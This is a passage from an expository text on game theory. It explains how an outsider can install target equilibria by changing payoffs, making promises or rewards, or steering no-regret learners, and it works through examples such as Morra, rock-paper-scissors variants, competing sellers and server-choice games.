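Dividing by the probabilities makes the supported actions tie. The second player chooses the next action on the circle with probability qⱼ, which cancels the qⱼ in the denominator, so the first player's expected loss from that action is c/pᵢ. The expected gain from the action after that is also c/pᵢ, because its probability cancels in the same way. Every action in the support therefore earns 0 on average. Wu and colleagues also find that the determinant of the bordered matrix is always positive, so the matrix is invertible.

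Suppose, for example, that the first player should choose A or B with equal probability, the second should choose A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, and neither should choose C. With only two actions on the circle, the action after the next is the one the player started from. The construction gives this table:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 1 | −1/3 | 1 |
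| First player: B | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| First player: C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Against the second player's target strategy, A earns 1 a quarter of the time and loses 1/3 otherwise, for an average of 0. B also averages 0, while C always loses 1. With three actions per player and equal target probabilities, the construction produces ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number changes the stakes, and adding a constant to it changes the value, but neither changes the equilibrium.

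### Relax and Perturb

The attacker wants to meet the conditions with the smallest change to the payoffs, and replacing the entire table with an extended rock-paper-scissors game would usually be a large change. Since the target probabilities are fixed, the ties and inequalities are linear in the payoffs, as they were for pure targets. Invertibility is harder to handle, because the average of two tables that meet the condition may not meet it. For instance, averaging matching pennies with a copy in which the other player wins on a match gives a table of zeros, which fails the condition.

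The algorithm by Wu and colleagues, Relax and Perturb, avoids this difficulty by ignoring invertibility at first. It finds the lowest-cost payoff table in which the supported actions tie, the others are worse by at least ι, and every payoff is at least λ inside its permitted bounds. This is a convex program if the cost function is convex, and a linear program if the attacker minimises the one-time cost. The algorithm then draws a random number ε between −λ and λ and adds ε times the extended rock-paper-scissors game for the target to the table. The λ margin keeps the new payoffs within their bounds.

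The addition preserves the ties and the value, because all supported actions earn 0 in the extended game. Drawing ε at random makes the bordered matrix invertible with probability 1, since only finitely many values of ε leave it singular. If the matrix is already invertible, the attacker can skip this step.

A game whose payoffs are all zero shows why the random addition may be needed. Suppose each player has two actions and the target is for both players to choose between them with equal probability. All the ties already hold, so the convex program changes nothing. The algorithm then adds a small game of matching pennies with stakes of |ε|, at a one-time cost of 4|ε|. The attacker can make this cost arbitrarily small but not zero. With pure targets, the minimum cost was unattainable because the inequalities had to be strict. Here every action is in the support, so the minimum is unattainable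 only because of the invertibility requirement.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the margins are small enough to leave a permitted value, the algorithm has a solution and, with probability 1, makes the target the only equilibrium. The cost approaches the minimum possible as the margins shrink. For the one-time cost and other piecewise-linear costs, it exceeds that minimum by an amount at most proportional to the larger of ι and λ.

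For the theorem to hold, the attacker should also choose λ no larger than ι, or draw only positive values of ε. Actions outside the support do badly in the extended game, so adding a negative multiple of that game makes them more attractive. If the multiple is larger in size than ι, it can eliminate the margin that kept those actions worse.

In a test on one four-by-four game, the cost had converged by the time the margins fell to 10⁻⁴, and λ affected it more than ι did. Some runs used a λ larger than ι, so their costs alone do not show that the target was the only equilibrium.

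Tests of how the method scales used five random tables for each size, doubling the number of actions per player from 2 to 512. The targets used one action, half the actions or all of them. At 512 actions per player, the table has 262,144 entries, and the slowest run took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop. The method also has a version for games of several steps.

### Making Morra fair

In the simplified version of two-finger Morra, each player shows one or two fingers. If the total is even, the first player wins that amount, and if it is odd, the second player does. At equilibrium both players show one finger with probability 7/12. Wu and colleagues keep these strategies but remove the first player's average loss of 1/12 per round:

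| First player shows | Original, against one | Original, against two | Fair, against one | Fair, against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | −3 | 2.04 | −2.86 |
| Two | −3 | 4 | −2.86 | 4 |

Each row averages 0 against the second player's strategy only if 7 times its first payoff plus 5 times its second equals 0. The columns must satisfy the same equation, so every fair table with these strategies is a multiple of the table with 25 and −35 in the top row and −35 and 49 in the bottom row.

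The designer only has to choose the multiple. A multiple of 4/49 minimizes the one-time cost, at 16/49, or about 0.327. It leaves the payoff of 4 unchanged and changes the others to 100/49 and −20/7. Adding 1/12 to every entry would also make the game fair, but at a slightly higher cost of 1/3.

### Simplifying a five-action game

Rock-Paper-Scissors-Fire-Water adds two actions to the usual game. Fire beats Rock, Paper and Scissors, all three of them beat Water, and Water beats Fire. At the only equilibrium, players choose Fire and Water a third of the time each and the other actions a ninth of the time each. Wu and colleagues wanted a version that people would find easier to play, with all five actions equally likely. Two entries have to change:

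| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 → −3 |
| Water | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 → 3 | 0 |

Against an opponent who chooses uniformly, an action's average payoff is the sum of its row divided by five. In the original table, Fire's row adds up to 2, Water's to −2, and the others to 0. The new table lowers Fire's payoff for losing to Water by 2 and raises Water's payoff for winning by 2, so every row adds up to 0. These changes total 4, and no smaller total would work, because the sums for Fire and Water start 4 apart and must become equal.

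Another existing game, Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard, already has the uniform equilibrium, but changing the original table into it would cost 8. Its advantage is that it uses only draws and equal-sized wins and losses, whereas the lower-cost table needs a win that counts triple. Wu and colleagues left open the question of how to restrict payoffs to a fixed list, and Han and colleagues have since answered it only for pure-strategy targets.

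Installing a strategy can also change who benefits from the game. The full version of two-finger Morra has four actions per player, a value of 0 and infinitely many equilibria. Relax and Perturb made uniform play the only equilibrium by changing two entries by 2 each, but the first player then loses an average of 0.25 per round. Changing four entries by 1 each can install the same strategies with the same total change and keep the value at 0. A designer who cares about fairness should therefore specify the value as well as the strategies.

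A mixed equilibrium gives players less reason to stay with the target than a strict one does. In the modified five-action game, a player whose opponent chooses uniformly can play Rock every time and still average 0. That player would lose on average only if the opponent noticed and switched to Paper or Fire. The attacker therefore depends on the players solving the game and following the solution exactly.

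In a zero-sum game, a strict pure equilibrium rules out other coarse correlated equilibria, but a unique mixed equilibrium does not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a mediator could tell both players to choose the same action, with each action equally likely. The game would always end in a draw, and neither player could do better on average by committing to a fixed action in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

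### Recommendations in general-sum games

The uniqueness proof relies on equilibrium strategies being interchangeable, so it does not apply to general-sum games. Unique mixed equilibria also exist outside the two-player zero-sum setting. *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (2026) gives an example with any number of players arranged in a circle, each with two actions. Every player wants to match the next one, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action with equal probability. If the payoffs change by a sufficiently small amount, the equilibrium is still unique and everyone still randomises. But the paper does not show how to find the smallest change that installs a given mixed target, and Wu and colleagues leave general-sum games to future work.

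McMahan and colleagues instead use a mediator who recommends an action to each player. Players can then base their actions on recommendations that carry information about what the others will do. This makes it possible to install some randomised behaviour strictly, meaning that any player who disobeys gets a lower expected payoff.

In the two-seller game, suppose the supplier fears that two permanently high prices will attract a regulator. It would like one seller to offer a discount from time to time, but never both at once. A mediator therefore chooses among three combinations of prices with equal probability:

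| | Seller 2 told High | Seller 2 told Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 told High | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Seller 1 told Low | 1/3 | 0 |

A seller told High thinks the rival is equally likely to price High or Low, while a seller told Low knows the rival will price High. Because these beliefs differ, a change to the payoffs can give each seller a strict reason to obey whichever recommendation it receives.

McMahan and colleagues prove that some payoffs make a distribution a strict correlated equilibrium if and only if, for every player, any two recommendations the player might receive lead to different beliefs about the other players. The beliefs must differ because a player told High must expect a higher payoff from High than from Low, while a player told Low must expect the reverse, and the same beliefs cannot satisfy both requirements.

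To prove that different beliefs are also sufficient, they construct suitable payoffs. Let σᵢⱼ be player i's belief about the others after a recommendation of j, written as a list of probabilities. The payoff is:

*uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) = σᵢⱼ(a₋ᵢ) / ‖σᵢⱼ‖,*

where ‖σᵢⱼ‖ is the length of this list as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each action then pays most when the others do what its recommendation led the player to expect. A player who is told j but chooses k loses ‖σᵢⱼ‖(1 − cos θ) on average, where θ is the angle between the two beliefs. This loss is positive whenever the beliefs differ.

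Each of the two sellers would earn about 0.71 by pricing High, whatever the rival did. A seller who priced Low would earn 1 if the rival priced High and 0 if the rival priced Low. A seller told to price High would expect 0.71 from obeying and 0.5 from disobeying, while one told to price Low would expect 1 from obeying and 0.71 from disobeying.

*Correlated optimin* (2026) points out that when players randomise independently, as in a Nash equilibrium, a player learns nothing about the others from a recommendation. A player's belief is therefore the same after every recommendation, so a mixed Nash equilibrium cannot meet the condition for strictness.

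The construction proves that suitable payoffs exist, but it does not take the original payoffs into account. Because the target distribution is fixed, the attacker can use a linear program to find the smallest change to the original payoffs. In the original two-seller game, a seller told Low already prefers to obey, since discounting alone earns 8 and matching the High price earns 6. But a seller told High expects 3.5 from obeying and 5.5 from discounting.

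The supplier can fix this by cutting each seller's payoff from 3 to −1.02 when both discount, which reduces the expected payoff of 5.5 to 3.49. The two cuts total 8.04. No smaller change gives a margin of 0.01, because each payoff counts for only half of the seller's expected payoff. Making High dominant for both sellers would take the same total change, and making High-High a strict equilibrium would take half as much.

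Although the recommended distribution is a strict correlated equilibrium, the altered table also has two strict pure equilibria, in each of which one seller always discounts and the other never does. The supplier needs the sellers to trust the mediator and to expect each other to follow its recommendations.

### When players must decide before hearing the recommendation

A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to deter players from committing to an action in advance, so it is easier to make strict. McMahan and colleagues show that it is enough if, for each player who may receive more than one recommendation, two of those recommendations lead to different beliefs.

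With two actions, this requirement is the same as the one for a correlated equilibrium, so the two differ only with three or more actions. Suppose a seller can also charge a Medium price. Whether told to price High or Medium, the seller believes the rival is equally likely to price High or Low. A seller told to price Low knows the rival will price High. No payoffs can make both High and Medium strictly best when recommended, so a strict correlated equilibrium is impossible. But a seller who commits to High or Medium in advance loses the benefit of knowing when to price Low. With suitable payoffs, this loss makes following the mediator strictly better than any commitment.

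### Players who tolerate small losses

As with pure targets, if players accept any strategy whose payoff is within ε of the best one, the margin must exceed ε. Even this does not guarantee perfect obedience, because a player who disobeys the recommendation 1% of the time loses only about 1% of the margin. McMahan and colleagues therefore limit their results for Nash and correlated equilibria to deviations that never play the target or recommended action.

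For a correlated target, the achievable margin depends on how much the beliefs differ. If payoffs must lie between −B and B, the construction works for any margin ε up to Bγ, where γ is the smallest value of ‖σᵢⱼ‖(1 − cos θ) over all players and pairs of actions. For the two sellers, γ is about 0.21.

The attacker can sometimes achieve a much larger margin than this guarantee. In the sellers' case, the largest possible margin is 2B/3, more than three times the guarantee. The supplier could reach it by setting a seller's payoff to 0 when both price High, 2B/3 when only that seller discounts, B when only the other seller discounts, and −B when both discount. Disobeying either recommendation would then lower the seller's expected payoff by 2B/3.

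For a coarse correlated target, players may also randomise over their commitments, because a mixture of losing commitments still loses. But a commitment loses nothing when it matches the recommendation, so the expected loss must weight each recommendation by its probability. McMahan and colleagues include these weights in their derivation but omit them from the final bound, so the bound overstates the margin their construction guarantees. For the two sellers, the formula without weights gives 0.21B. The correct figure is about 0.10B, because a seller who commits to High loses only in the one round in three when the mediator would have recommended Low.

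## Payments made during play and payments only promised

The one-time cost counts every entry an attacker changes, whether or not the players ever reach that entry. This is a poor measure for an attacker that pays in money, because an attack with a high one-time cost can end up requiring no payment. A supplier that promises rebates owes only those for the prices that the sellers set, and a government collects no fines if the threat of a fine stops the pollution.

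### Running cost

The running cost is what the attacker pays in an average round once the players have settled on the target. Wu and colleagues, who call it the "forever cost", define it for two-player zero-sum games as

*Σ pᵢ qⱼ |R(i, j) − R°(i, j)|, summed over all pairs of actions i and j,*

where pᵢ and qⱼ are the target probabilities and R° and R are the old and new payoff tables. Because the formula uses absolute values, the attacker pays for lowering a payoff as well as for raising one, and never earns money from a fine.

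A pure target puts all the probability on one cell. If the attacker changes only other entries in that cell's row and column, the running cost is zero, because players at the equilibrium never reach the changed entries. For example, the attack that makes Rock-Rock the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors changes two such entries, at a one-time cost of 2.02 and no running cost.

Limits on the payoffs can rule this out. If the only permitted payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, an attacker that wants the first player to play Rock and the second to play Paper must turn the first player's loss into a draw, which costs the attacker 1 in every round.

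With a mixed target, the players keep reaching the changed cells. The simplified version of Rock-Paper-Scissors-Fire-Water changes two entries by 2 each, and uniform play reaches each of them once every 25 rounds on average, so the running cost is 0.16. In two-finger Morra, any fair version with the same equilibrium strategies must give the first player an extra 1/12 per round on average, so the running cost is at least 1/12. The version that Wu and colleagues found has a running cost of exactly 1/12, and so does adding 1/12 to every entry, but their one-time costs differ.

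### Steering players with promises

Monderer and Tennenholtz give their outsider less power. It can promise the players non-negative payments that depend on the actions they choose, but it cannot fine them or remove any of their options. They also assume less about the players, who need only avoid dominated strategies. Promises implement a set of acceptable profiles if, once the promises are added to the payoffs, every combination of undominated strategies is in the set. They are a k-implementation if the outsider also owes at most k in total at each of these combinations.

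In their main example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half of what it would get there alone.

| | Agent 2: Fast | Agent 2: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: Slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Either way of splitting the servers is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses Fast four times out of five, so they end up on the same server 68% of the time.

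Suppose the outsider wants Agent 1 on the fast server and Agent 2 on the slow one. It promises Agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose Fast, and Agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose Slow.

| | Agent 2: Fast | Agent 2: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: Slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now better for Agent 1 whatever Agent 2 does, and Slow is better for Agent 2 whatever Agent 1 does. The agents choose different servers, as the outsider wanted, and the outsider pays nothing because both promises apply only when they share a server. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, compare such promises to insurance. Agent 1 can safely choose Fast because the outsider would compensate it for a clash. The outsider could have favoured Agent 2 instead, also without paying, so it decides who gets 6 and who gets 4.

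### The price of a profile

For a single pure target profile a, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible payment is

*k(a) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Rᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],*

where x ranges over all of player i's actions, including the target action. The price is the sum of the most that each player could gain by deviating alone from the target.

To leave the players with only one profile, the outsider must make each player's target action dominant. The outsider promises money only for target actions, because promising it for any other action would make that action more attractive. When everyone else plays the target, the promise to player i must be at least as large as the most that player could gain by deviating. The outsider pays only the promises for this situation, because the players never reach the others. The promises for those other situations can therefore be as large as dominance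 requires.

Dominance also requires the target action to be strictly better in at least one situation. If every player has at least two actions, the outsider can make it strictly better at an outcome other than the target. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the outsider has to pay 1 to get one player to choose the target action, while the other player is indifferent and needs only a promise of 0.1 to break the tie. The total payment is 1.1 if this promise applies at the target, but 1 if it applies only when the first player chooses an action that is now dominated.

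The outsider can therefore implement a profile at no cost exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium, since no player then gains by deviating.

At High-High in the two-seller game, each seller earns 6 but could earn 8 by undercutting, so removing the incentive to undercut costs the supplier 2 + 2 = 4. The supplier pays each seller 2 when both price High, and promises 2.01 to a seller who prices High alone. A seller then earns as much from High as from Low if the other prices High, and slightly more from High if the other prices Low. The supplier must pay the 4 in every round for as long as it wants high prices.

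A supplier can avoid these payments if it can also lower payoffs. It reduces the payoff for undercutting from 8 to 5.99, perhaps by penalizing discounts, and still promises to pay a seller who prices High alone.

| | Payoff at High-High | Payoff for undercutting | Payoff for pricing High alone | One-time cost | Paid per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 6 → 8 | 8 | 1 → 3.01 | 8.02 | 4 |
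| Promises and penalties | 6 | 8 → 5.99 | 1 → 3.01 | 8.04 | 0 |

The one-time costs are almost the same, but after 100 rounds the first supplier has paid 400 and the second nothing.

The price formula holds for general-sum games with any number of players, but only if the outsider cannot lower payoffs. Wu and colleagues' result that the running cost is zero assumes a zero-sum game, an attacker that can raise or lower payoffs, and players who find the equilibrium. The second row of the table covers a general-sum game in which the outsider can lower payoffs, and it assumes only that the sellers avoid dominated strategies.

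### Using promises to do harm

Eidenbenz and colleagues show that an outsider can also make the players worse off without paying anything. In their example, two bank robbers can each stay silent, testify against the other or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year for a minor crime. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves four years. If both testify, each serves three years. If either confesses, the police have enough evidence to convict both, and each serves four years. Testifying is the rational choice, so both testify and serve three years.

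The police chief then makes an offer. A robber who confesses while the other testifies will serve two years instead of four. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent will go free and get a share of the loot that is worth as much to him as avoiding a year in prison. Confessing is now better than testifying in both cases, and no worse if the other robber confesses too. Both therefore confess, so neither part of the offer applies and each serves four years.

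The offer is free because mutual confession was already an equilibrium. Once one robber has confessed, the other serves four years whether or not they confess. But confessing was a dominated strategy, so neither robber would have chosen it without the offer. An outsider can therefore use promises to move players to an equilibrium they would otherwise have good reason to avoid.

Eidenbenz and colleagues judge whether an intervention is worthwhile by its leverage, which for a benevolent designer is the players' gain minus the payment. At High-High the sellers' combined profit rises from 6 to 12 at a cost of 4, so the leverage is 2. A malicious designer must count each payment twice, once as an expense and once because the payment benefits the players the designer wants to harm. The police chief pays nothing and adds two years to the combined sentences, so the malicious leverage is also 2.

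### Mixed targets and hidden payoffs

The result about free implementation extends to mixed equilibria, but only if the outsider can observe the probabilities the players use. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest the example of a system administrator who runs programs submitted by users and can read their code. An outsider who sees only the players' actions can instead randomise for them and send each player a recommendation.

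In the server game, for example, the outsider could toss a coin to decide which agent to send to the fast server, so that each agent would get 5 on average. The outsider also promises 13 to an agent who obeys while the other disobeys. This is one more than twice the largest payoff in the game, enough to make obedience dominant. If both agents obey, the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this method works for every correlated equilibrium. The supplier could also use it when recommending occasional discounts to the two sellers, so that neither would have to rely on the other to follow the recommendation.

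When the outsider does not know the payoffs, it may be unable to get the choices it wants, however much money it promises. Suppose a player is in one of two games and only the player knows which. In the first, the outsider wants the player to choose Up, but Up pays 0 and Down pays 7. In the second, it wants the player to choose Down, but Down pays 4 and Up pays 5. Because the outsider sees only the player's action, it must promise the same amounts in both games. To work in both, the promise for Up would have to be at least 7 larger than the promise for Down and also at least 1 smaller, which is impossible.

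Monderer and Tennenholtz show that some auctions avoid this problem. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles of goods, and stating a value for every possible bundle may take a very long bid. An outsider who wants bidders to use only certain bundles can see which bundles they use, but not whether their bids are honest. It promises a large sum to each bidder who keeps to the permitted bundles if another bidder does not. This works in a standard auction design that charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others and never allocates goods that add nothing to a bidder's stated value. Bidders then have no reason to misstate their values when bidding on the permitted bundles, and they all comply, so the outsider pays nothing.

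### When several outcomes are acceptable

Accepting several outcomes can be much cheaper than insisting on one. In an example by Eidenbenz and colleagues, each of four profiles costs 11 to implement on its own, but the set of four costs only 2. The outsider must still make the unacceptable strategies unattractive, but need not pay players to prefer one acceptable strategy to another.

However, finding the cheapest promises for a set is difficult. Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems. They also gave a fast algorithm for a variant in which every acceptable strategy must remain undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both. The proof relied on certain games having no cheap implementation, but some did, and in one game the algorithm gave a cost of 5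 when 3 was enough.

In the published version of *Game Implementation*, Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023) prove that both problems are NP-hard even with two players. The original problem remains NP-hard when the budget is zero. For each unacceptable strategy, the outsider must choose an acceptable one to dominate it. These choices determine which profiles the players can still reach, and therefore which promised payments the outsider has to make.

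The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a game. The goal of the puzzle is to select groups of three items from a given list so that every item is in exactly one selected group. In the game, each item becomes an unacceptable strategy, and the outsider must choose a group containing that item to dominate it. The payoffs are set so that choosing overlapping groups costs money, so promises that cost nothing exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

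Chen and colleagues also describe which sets of strategy profiles an outsider can implement for free. For each unacceptable strategy, the player must have an acceptable one that does at least as well whenever the other players keep to acceptable strategies. If the set contains only one profile, this condition defines a Nash equilibrium. The condition is easy to check for any given set, but a set that fails it may contain a smaller one that meets it, and the number of smaller sets grows exponentially with the size of the original set.

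The problem is still NP-hard even when each player has only two strategies and a payoff that depends on only three other players. Chen and colleagues can solve the variant in which all acceptable strategies must survive if there are few players and few strategies. Their algorithm corrects one by Eidenbenz and colleagues, and they prove it correct for games with enough unacceptable strategy combinations to attach the necessary promises to.

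These results offer little protection against an attacker, because they concern the cheapest promises in the worst case and an attacker can use more expensive ones. It can use the price formula to find the cheapest single profile in the acceptable set, which takes little computation. If the set contains a pure equilibrium, the price is zero. Otherwise the attacker may overpay, paying 11 instead of 2 in the example above, but the attack will still work.

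### Rewards in games without end

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic*, study systems that run indefinitely. Each player wants the highest average payoff over time, and an outsider with a limited budget attaches rewards to the states of the system. The outsider wants a statement about the whole run to be true, such as "the robots do not keep colliding". The paper discusses taxes and subsidies as the usual tools for such problems, but its model allows only subsidies.

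In one example, two robots deliver parcels on a grid three squares wide and two squares high. Each travels back and forth between opposite corners and can pass through either the upper or the lower middle square. Both routes give the same payoff, so in some equilibria the robots repeatedly meet in the middle. To prevent this, the outsider gives one robot an extra 1 for each of two moves on the lower route. This raises the robot's average payoff from 0.5 to 1 per move and makes it take the lower route in every equilibrium. A similar reward sends the other robot through the upper square.

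The first robot's rewards use only 2 units of the budget, because the budget counts each reward once, however often the robot collects it, if at all. The robot collects a reward of 1 on every second move for as long as it runs, so the budget, like the one-time cost, is a poor guide to what the outsider will eventually pay.

The difficulty of finding suitable rewards depends on how the outsider states the goal. For goals in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after a very long time. Checking whether a system satisfies such a goal is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure designing the rewards is no harder.

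The problem is easier when the goal only requires that certain conditions keep recurring if certain others do. It is then NP-complete if the outsider needs just one equilibrium that meets the goal. If every equilibrium must meet it, the problem moves up to the next level of complexity, Σ₂ᵖ, because the outsider must find suitable rewards and also rule out every bad equilibrium.

### When the outsider is also a player

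A player can also promise payments to the other players. Anderson, Shoham and Altman studied this in 2010 under the name internal implementation. The player making the promises pays out of its own winnings, so each promise changes that player's incentives as well as those of the others.

In the server game, Agent 1 can secure the fast server without any help by promising Agent 2 a payment of 4.01 if both choose Slow. Slow is then dominant for Agent 2, so Agent 1 chooses Fast, gets 6 and pays nothing. But Agent 2 could make the same promise. The two payments would then cancel out when both choose Slow, and the agents would be back in the original game.

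Promises between the two sellers have to be more elaborate. Suppose Seller 1 wants to be the only one to price Low, which pays it 8. It promises Seller 2 2.01 for pricing High against a Low price, so that Seller 2 earns 3.01 instead of the 3 it would get by matching. But this leaves Seller 1 with 5.99, less than the 6 it could get by pricing High too. If Seller 1 switched to High, Seller 2 would want to undercut it, and the arrangement would fail. Seller 1 can prevent this by also promising Seller 2 a payment of 1 if both price High.

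| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: High | 5, 7 | 1, 8 |
| Seller 1: Low | 5.99, 3.01 | 3, 3 |

Low is now dominant for Seller 1, and Seller 2's best reply is High. Seller 1 earns almost twice what it did at Low-Low. It pays 2.01 every round but never has to pay the additional 1, which serves only to keep it from raising its own price.

### What happens if players doubt the promises

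All these results assume the players believe the promises. If a player thinks the outsider will pay with probability h, a promise of 10 is worth only 10h to that player. In the server game, Agent 1 needs at least 1 to stay on Fast when Agent 2 also chooses Fast, so Fast remains dominant for Agent 1 as long as h is at least 10%. Agent 2 needs at least 4 to stay on Slow when Agent 1 chooses Slow, so h must be at least 40% for Slow to remain dominant for Agent 2.

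The outsider can offset greater doubt by promising more, which costs nothing if the promises never come due. With promises of 100, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 4%, although the agents may find it harder to believe that the outsider could afford so much. Doubt raises the cost of promises that do come due. If each seller thought the supplier had only a 50% chance of paying, the supplier would have to offer each of them 4 instead of 2 at High-High, and would pay a total of 8 per round instead of 4 if it kept its word.

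If nobody believes the outsider at all, the two agents might still split the servers as the outsider wants, because that is an equilibrium of the original game, but the two sellers would go back to pricing Low.

Sellers who are paid every round can also see that the supplier keeps its promises. The agents in the server game never see a payment, so they can't tell an outsider with no money from one that would pay. A bluff can therefore work until someone tests it. At that point, the outsider may have no immediate reason to pay, because the players have already made their choices.

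A binding contract or a deposit would make the promises more credible. In the server game, a deposit of 10 would cover everything the outsider could owe in a round, because only one promise can apply at a time. So even a free implementation may tie up money. Some systems make the players provide the deposit. Chen and colleagues mention the Ethereum blockchain, where participants who validate transactions put up a stake and can lose it if they deviate from the consensus.

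Monderer and Tennenholtz point out two other ways an outsider may end up paying for promises it expected to be free. The first is system failure. If each agent ended up on the wrong server in 1% of rounds, the outsider would pay about 0.2 per round on average. The second is collusion. With promises of 10, the two agents could both choose Fast and collect a combined 16, instead of the 10 they get when they split the servers, and Agent 1 could share the extra money with Agent 2.

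The agents would have no incentive to collude if the outsider made smaller promises, of at most 4 for a clash on the fast server and at most 6 for a clash on the slow one. But Agent 1 would then have to believe that the chance of payment was at least 25%, and Agent 2 that it was at least two thirds.

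## Steering players who learn by repeated play

Players who learn from experience try different actions, keep track of what they earn and gradually favour whatever has paid best. An outsider can therefore influence them by changing what they earn, even if they don't believe a promise or know that anyone has made one. But they take time to respond, and the outsider may have to pay for the rounds in which they are still learning that the target is worth choosing.

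### How a learner abandons a worse action

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the one action that was best overall, given what the other players did. Suppose that over four rounds of the original two-seller game, Seller 2 prices High, High, Low and High, while Seller 1 prices High, Low, High and High. Seller 1 earns 6, 8, 1 and 6, for a total of 21. It would have earned 8, 8, 3 and 8, for a total of 27, by pricing Low in every round, so its regret is 6.

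A no-regret learner is a player whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret approaches zero. Seller 1 earns 2 more from Low than from High whatever its rival does, so each round it prices High adds 2 to its regret. If its regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, it can have priced High at most 5√T times, which is 5% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.5% of the first million.

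One common algorithm, multiplicative weights, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ηG), where G is the total that the action would have earned so far and η is a small learning rate. With η = 0.1, Low is about seven times as likely as High after ten rounds and about 400 times as likely after thirty. A seller that sees only its own profit can use EXP3.P, which estimates what each action would have earned and still tries every action occasionally. The regret of EXP3.P also grows roughly as √T.

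Regret doesn't account for how the other players would have reacted. If Seller 1 had always priced Low, Seller 2 might have stopped pricing High, but Seller 1's regret is calculated from the prices Seller 2 actually set. Two no-regret sellers therefore still end up at Low-Low.

An attacker steering players who learn by repeated play should make the target actions dominant by a margin that is not too small. Players who read the payoff table may respond to a margin of 0.01. But the number of times learners can deviate from the target actions is limited to their regret divided by the margin, so the limit is a hundred times higher with a margin of 0.01 than with a margin of 1.

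### Changing the game as it is played

Ma and colleagues study an attacker who can choose a new payoff table before every round of a game whose players see only their own results. The attacker knows the original game and how fast the players' regret can grow. The cost of the attack counts only changes to the cell that the players reach. The attacker wants the players to choose the target in all but o(T) of the T rounds, at a total cost of o(T). Here o(T) means a quantity that grows more slowly than T, so the share of rounds off target and the average cost per round both approach zero.

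The main idea is to leave the payoffs at the target profile unchanged and change the others so that each player's target action is dominant. The players then choose other profiles less and less often, and the attacker alters payoffs only in the rounds when they do.

The simpler of two algorithms, the interior design, requires every player's payoff at the target to lie strictly inside the permitted range. Ma and colleagues use losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. In terms of payoffs, if d of the M players choose their target actions, player i receives

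*Rᵢ + (1 − d/M)ρ for choosing the target action, and Rᵢ − (d/M)ρ for any other action,*

where Rᵢ is player i's original payoff at the target and ρ is small enough to keep the new payoffs within the range. The target action is better by (1 − 1/M)ρ whatever the others do. At the target itself, d equals M and nothing changes.

In the two-seller game, payoffs range from 1 to 8 and High-High pays 6, so the supplier can set ρ to 2. It can also keep any original payoff that already favours the target by more than the design requires, such as the 3 for pricing Low together. The result is:

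| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: High | 6, 6 | 7, 5 |
| Seller 1: Low | 5, 7 | 3, 3 |

High is now better by at least 1. The supplier pays nothing at High-High or Low-Low, and 9 whenever the sellers choose different prices. The one-time cost would be 18, compared with 12 for the cheapest table with a margin of 1, because the design is only meant to make the total grow more slowly than T.

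The proof in Ma and colleagues uses the same argument as the Seller 1 example. Each deviation adds at least the margin to a player's regret, so if regret grows as T^α, the number of deviations grows no faster than that. The cost of each deviation is bounded, so the total cost also grows no faster than T^α. For players using EXP3.P, the number of deviations and the total cost both grow roughly as √T.

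### Targets at the edge of the range

The interior design fails if the target gives a player the worst permitted payoff. Suppose the attacker wants the first player to choose Rock and the second to choose Paper, so that the first player always loses. The attacker cannot make the alternatives worse than a loss, so it must make the target slightly better than one. It therefore has to change payoffs even when the players choose the target.

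The boundary design reduces this payment over time. It starts from a game in which the target ends in a draw and the target actions are dominant, and moves gradually towards a game in which every combination of actions gives the original target result. At round t, the starting game has weight t^(α+ε−1), where the attacker chooses ε between 0 and 1 − α. In the Rock-Paper example with ε = 0.3, the first player's payoff at the target is 0 in the first round, −0.75 after 1,000 rounds and −0.96 after 10 million.

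The margin also shrinks, so the attacker must not reduce the weight too quickly. Up to round T, the margin is at least proportional to T^(α+ε−1), so a learner whose regret grows as T^α can deviate on the order of T^(1−ε) times. The changes to the target's payoff add up to about T^(α+ε). A larger ε reduces the number of deviations but increases the total change to the target's payoff, and the two grow at the same rate when ε = (1 − α)/2. Ma and colleagues calculate that, with this choice of ε, the total payoff change and the number of deviations both grow as T^(3/4) against EXP3.P.

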